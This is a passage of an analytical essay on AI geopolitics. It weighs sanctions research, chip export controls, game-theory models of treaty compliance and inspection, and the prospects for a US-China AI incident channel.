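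The same draft would put chips under central supervision and have governments keep track of researchers, powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. The draft argues in response that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Others would rather spread the technology. Tang Jie, the founder of China's Zhipu AI, argues that broad access brings security because defenders get good models too. According to the draft, attackers could do great damage before defenders had repaired everything.

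Trump's refusal is the most immediate obstacle. He dislikes global rules but should find the bodies that Altman and Hassabis proposed in July easier to accept, because the United States would lead them. China, however, objects to American leadership, and without China such a body couldn't limit the pace of AI worldwide.

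## Under what conditions do these instruments succeed?

Political scientists and economists have long studied how often sanctions work and why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. Very little of this research is about AI, but it helps explain why the results of the last century's embargoes and treaties varied so much.

### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and found that sanctions succeeded in about a third. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, so a somewhat successful result (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) is enough.

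Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, applied a stricter test to an earlier edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. For Pape, sanctions succeed only if the target concedes a significant part of the demands, does so after the sanctions or the threat of them, and has no more plausible reason for conceding. Five cases passed:

5 ÷ 115 ≈ 4%

Force decided 18 of the other 35 cases. For example, the earlier edition counted Indian sanctions against Hyderabad in 1948 as a success, although the Indian army conquered the territory in four days. The target made no meaningful concession in eight cases. Six others were trade disputes, and three were unclear.

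Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape had re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could only lower the success rate. Still, cases like Hyderabad are hard to defend as successes. Pape's figure is the better guide to what sanctions can achieve alone, while the original, higher figure is the better guide for a government that would also use threats.

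Neither rate applies directly to chip controls. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which aim to hurt an economy until its government changes policy, from a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in its armed forces. An embargo can succeed without any concession, so the test is how long it holds back those improvements. But when Washington trades chip sales for rare earths, it is using the controls to bargain, and they succeed only if the other government makes a concession.

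Hufbauer and colleagues also compare success rates in different circumstances:

| Circumstance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner | 51% |
| More ambitious aims | 30% |
| Cordial relations beforehand | 46% |
| Hostile relations beforehand | 19% |
| Democratic target | 47% |
| Autocratic target | 28% |

Military force or the threat of it accompanied seven of the nine successes against hostile targets. Hufbauer and colleagues also conclude that sanctions seldom impair the military potential of an important power, which is close to the aim of the chip controls. By the same figures, American pressure to restrict chipmaking machines should work better on the Netherlands than on China, though it puts a valuable alliance at risk.

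Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, and failed ones 1.6%. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start. The United States tightened its chip controls in steps, and Chinese companies stocked up in between. But the difference in averages doesn't prove that higher costs made the sanctions succeed. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, found statistical problems in the earlier edition of their study that significantly affected its policy advice.

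### Chokepoints and substitutes

The power of chip controls comes more from the structure of the industry than from the size of the American economy. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe two ways a government can use its authority over the hubs of a network that others depend on. It can gather information from the hubs (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system banks use to send each other payment instructions. American officials searched its records for terrorists' money after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

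Chip controls let American officials deny chips to Chinese companies and also learn, through licence applications and location checks, who is building large data centres. But denying chips can reduce what officials learn. A Chinese company that switches to Huawei chips no longer needs an American licence, so officials know less about what it is doing.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the tactic as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". The advantage presumably lasts only as long as the target can't leave. Farrell and Newman leave the targets' responses, and the danger of overusing this power, as questions for further research. Other evidence suggests that targets build substitutes, though often slowly. Pape argues that states with modern administrations can usually reduce the damage from sanctions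 by finding substitutes. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians had talked of cutting it off from SWIFT, but few foreign banks joined.

Suppose a control leaves a country with a fifth of the chips it wants, all from its own factories, and those factories double their output every two years. They will meet the original demand after:

2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 4.6 years

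Suppose a hypothetical country under export controls makes fewer chips than it wants, but doubles its production every two years. If the number of chips it wants also doubles every two years, its production will never catch up. A control on a fast-growing technology can therefore keep working even while the target's own industry grows quickly.

Denial therefore works best when suppliers are few or all cooperate, and when the target needs many years to replace them. Enforcement matters because smuggled and rented chips also add to the target's supply. In the example, smuggling in another fifth would double what the country has.

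A narrow, publicly stated aim also helps, because allies then know why they are giving up sales and officials can tell when a control has achieved its purpose. American officials have given several aims for the chip controls, from slowing China's military to restarting mineral shipments, which makes it hard to say what would justify ending them.

Offering to lift an export control is useful if the aim is to change behaviour. Hufbauer and colleagues cite Libya, where the promise of sanctions relief helped persuade Muammar Gaddafi to hand over the suspects in the bombing of an American airliner and later to give up his weapons programmes. But a government that wants to keep a rival behind can't make such an offer without giving up its aim. The United States could bargain with some chips and withhold others permanently, but it would have to say which chips are in each group and keep to that.

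### When does it pay to keep an agreement?

A government that has signed an agreement can still cheat. Call its gain from undetected cheating G, its loss if caught L, and the probability of detection p. It does better by complying if:

pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose G is 60 and L is 40 (all numbers in this example are invented). Inspectors must then have more than a 60% chance of catching a violation. If they have a 70% chance, the expected loss of 28 exceeds the expected gain of 18.

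The loss L depends on how other governments respond when they discover a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If governments punish only half of the violations they discover, the expected L falls to 20 and the necessary probability of detection, p, rises to 75%. Inspectors caught North Korea early and it still got the bomb, so better detection would not have been enough.

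Detection also has to come early enough for others to respond before the cheating pays off. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a violation. A battleship takes three years to build, and rivals need a year to respond, so inspectors have 24 useful months:

1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 92%

A forbidden training run takes three months, and rivals need one month to respond, which leaves two:

1 − 0.9² = 19%

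With the same inspectors, a government would comply with the naval limit but break the AI limit. To have more than a 60% chance of detecting a violation within two months, inspectors would need about a 37% chance of detecting it each month. Governments could also act faster, for example by agreeing in advance on how to respond.

### The danger of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments often can't improve detection by letting in more inspectors, because inspections good enough to catch cheating may also expose the inspected state to attack. For example, an inspector looking for banned missiles at a base also learns how well the base is defended.

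In this model, a deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. In the example above, the inspectors needed more than a 60% chance of detecting cheating. If the inspected government considers anything over 40% dangerous, no level of inspection suits both sides.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except violations, governments could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a government that cheated would be no better off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming. So fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare.

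In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had concealed his weapons programmes, but he lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

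The great powers had a similar problem between the world wars. They limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because spies could see the ships under construction. They couldn't agree on limits for land and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

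These cases, together with the Cold War, cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Political aims also matter, since Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after their politics changed, even though the limits were easy to monitor. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability and its opponents want to change the existing order. That goes too far, since rivals with conflicting interests can still reach deals in Coe and Vaynman's model.

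Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that can ease the trade-off: a neutral inspector who reports only violations, better sensors for watching from outside, and more open societies. Trusted clusters, the sealed data centres proposed for AI inspections, follow the first idea. But the Iraq case shows that the inspected government must also believe that no spy agency has infiltrated the inspections.

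### Where does AI fit?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain which dual-use technologies governments manage to limit. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. The other is how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else an inspector might see. Their data cover 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, for a total of 29 episodes:

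| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft: many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology: some agreements, a few with intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

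They call the last category the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

During the Cold War, satellites moved into the dead zone, where arms control tends to fail. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise an orbiting bomb, so the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, satellites served both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, although the same governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979, during the first round.

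Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the dead zone too. An inspector would have to examine an AI system's inner workings to tell its purpose, and governments won't allow that because the same technology will be used in so many of their weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call these obstacles insurmountable and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Other governments can observe the effects of behaviour, but only after the damage is done.

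The forecast is reasonable for military AI but less reasonable as a claim about every possible limit. Five episodes are weak evidence that something is impossible, and the authors had to judge both variables themselves. They also exclude components such as microprocessors from their data, so the results don't directly cover limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

A limit on all very large training runs would also make it unnecessary to tell military from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility between the wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to prevent mechanised armies. Such a ban would have been easy to verify but would have done too much damage to the civilian economy. Advocates of strict AI limits accept that kind of economic harm, which is why the researchers who design verification tend to be more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. Even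 with such a limit, however, inspecting data centres would still expose other secrets.

### The cases compared

This table applies the conditions to six instruments. The ratings are judgements based on each instrument's history:

| Instrument | Can a cheat get or make the goods? | Detection in time | Secrets exposed by checks | Cost of getting caught | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Hard at first, easier later | Weak, since it relied on exporters' honesty | Few | Low, and mostly for companies | Delayed some Soviet technology |
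| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hard | Good at declared sites, weak elsewhere | Moderate | Uneven | Far fewer nuclear states than expected |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Easy | Very weak | Many | Almost none | Missed a huge Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Moderately hard | Fair at declared sites | Moderate | Uneven | Destroyed declared stocks, but Syria cheated |
| AI chip controls | Hard for the best chips | Fair for large shipments, weak for rentals | Some customer data | High for companies, but often late | Slowed China's chips more than its models |
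| US-China incident channel | Doesn't apply | Depends on companies and victims | Some software flaws | Suspicion and possible retaliation | Untested |

The chip controls work in part because there are few suppliers and substitutes take a long time to develop. Enforcement is weaker, and the greatest weakness is the lack of a stable aim. CoCom had the opposite problem in its later years, because its members broadly agreed on the purpose but faced more competitors outside the group.

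The incident channel requires much less of governments than the treaties do, so weaker conditions may be enough. A government that hides an accident avoids embarrassment and keeps any software flaw secret. But if the victim traces the intrusion anyway, it may mistake the accident for an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding an accident gains a government 10 if it goes undiscovered and loses it 40 if it is discovered. Reporting is then the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. The channel also fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to deal with behaviour, since neither side has to open a laboratory to inspection.

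### Do denial and dialogue get in each other's way?

Denial can make an agreement easier to enforce by giving the target something to lose. In the earlier example, the target gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught, with a 50% chance of detection. Cheating is worthwhile because the expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 20. If the agreement also provides chips worth 30 to the target, and deliveries stop when it is caught cheating, the loss rises to 70 and the expected loss to 35, so complying becomes the better choice.

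The supplier cannot take back chips it has delivered, so it would have to deliver them gradually. More chips may also make cheating more rewarding. If they raised G from 60 to 80, the expected gain would be 40, and cheating would be worthwhile again. This leverage also shrinks as the target builds its own supply.

Denying China chips also makes inspections more threatening. An American inspector who counted China's chips for a treaty would learn how many were smuggled and perhaps who had supplied them, which BIS could use to tighten its controls. Beijing would have much the same reason to keep inspectors out as Saddam Hussein had. An amnesty for existing chips and a neutral inspectorate would reduce the problem, but the United States would have to give up some enforcement.

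The balance of power may be another obstacle to an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. If it takes the same view of AI, export controls that keep it behind will also delay an agreement. Removing the controls wouldn't guarantee an agreement, though, because once China had caught up, it might prefer to overtake the United States.

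Governments can restrict exports to a rival while negotiating with it, as they did during the Cold War. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control as one tool in a broader strategy to prevent war. The Western embargo coordinated through CoCom continued throughout. Combining the two is easiest when the talks concern something both sides fear, such as an accident, and neither side has to reveal technology that the other is trying to keep it from getting. A channel for communicating about AI incidents meets these conditions much better than a limit on training does.

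### What can a crisis change?

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. A crisis can give them a reason to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline agreement, and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed in August 1963.

The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972. The United States had proposed a freeze in 1964, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union refused the inspections it wanted. The United States wanted them because Soviet military rockets and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the agreement possible,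 while Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. On either account, the crisis made the superpowers want limits, but they also needed a way to check compliance.

Crises can also end talks. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a Paris summit due to discuss a nuclear test ban collapsed two weeks later. Some crises change nothing because a government hides them, as the Soviet Union did with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

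The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was public, and within ten weeks Washington and Beijing had announced a channel for AI incidents. The break-in probably helped bring this about, though both governments had already been discussing AI risks. Like the hotline, the channel is quick to set up and needs no inspectors. If a worse accident persuaded both governments to limit AI training, they would still lack a reliable way to check what each other's chips were doing.
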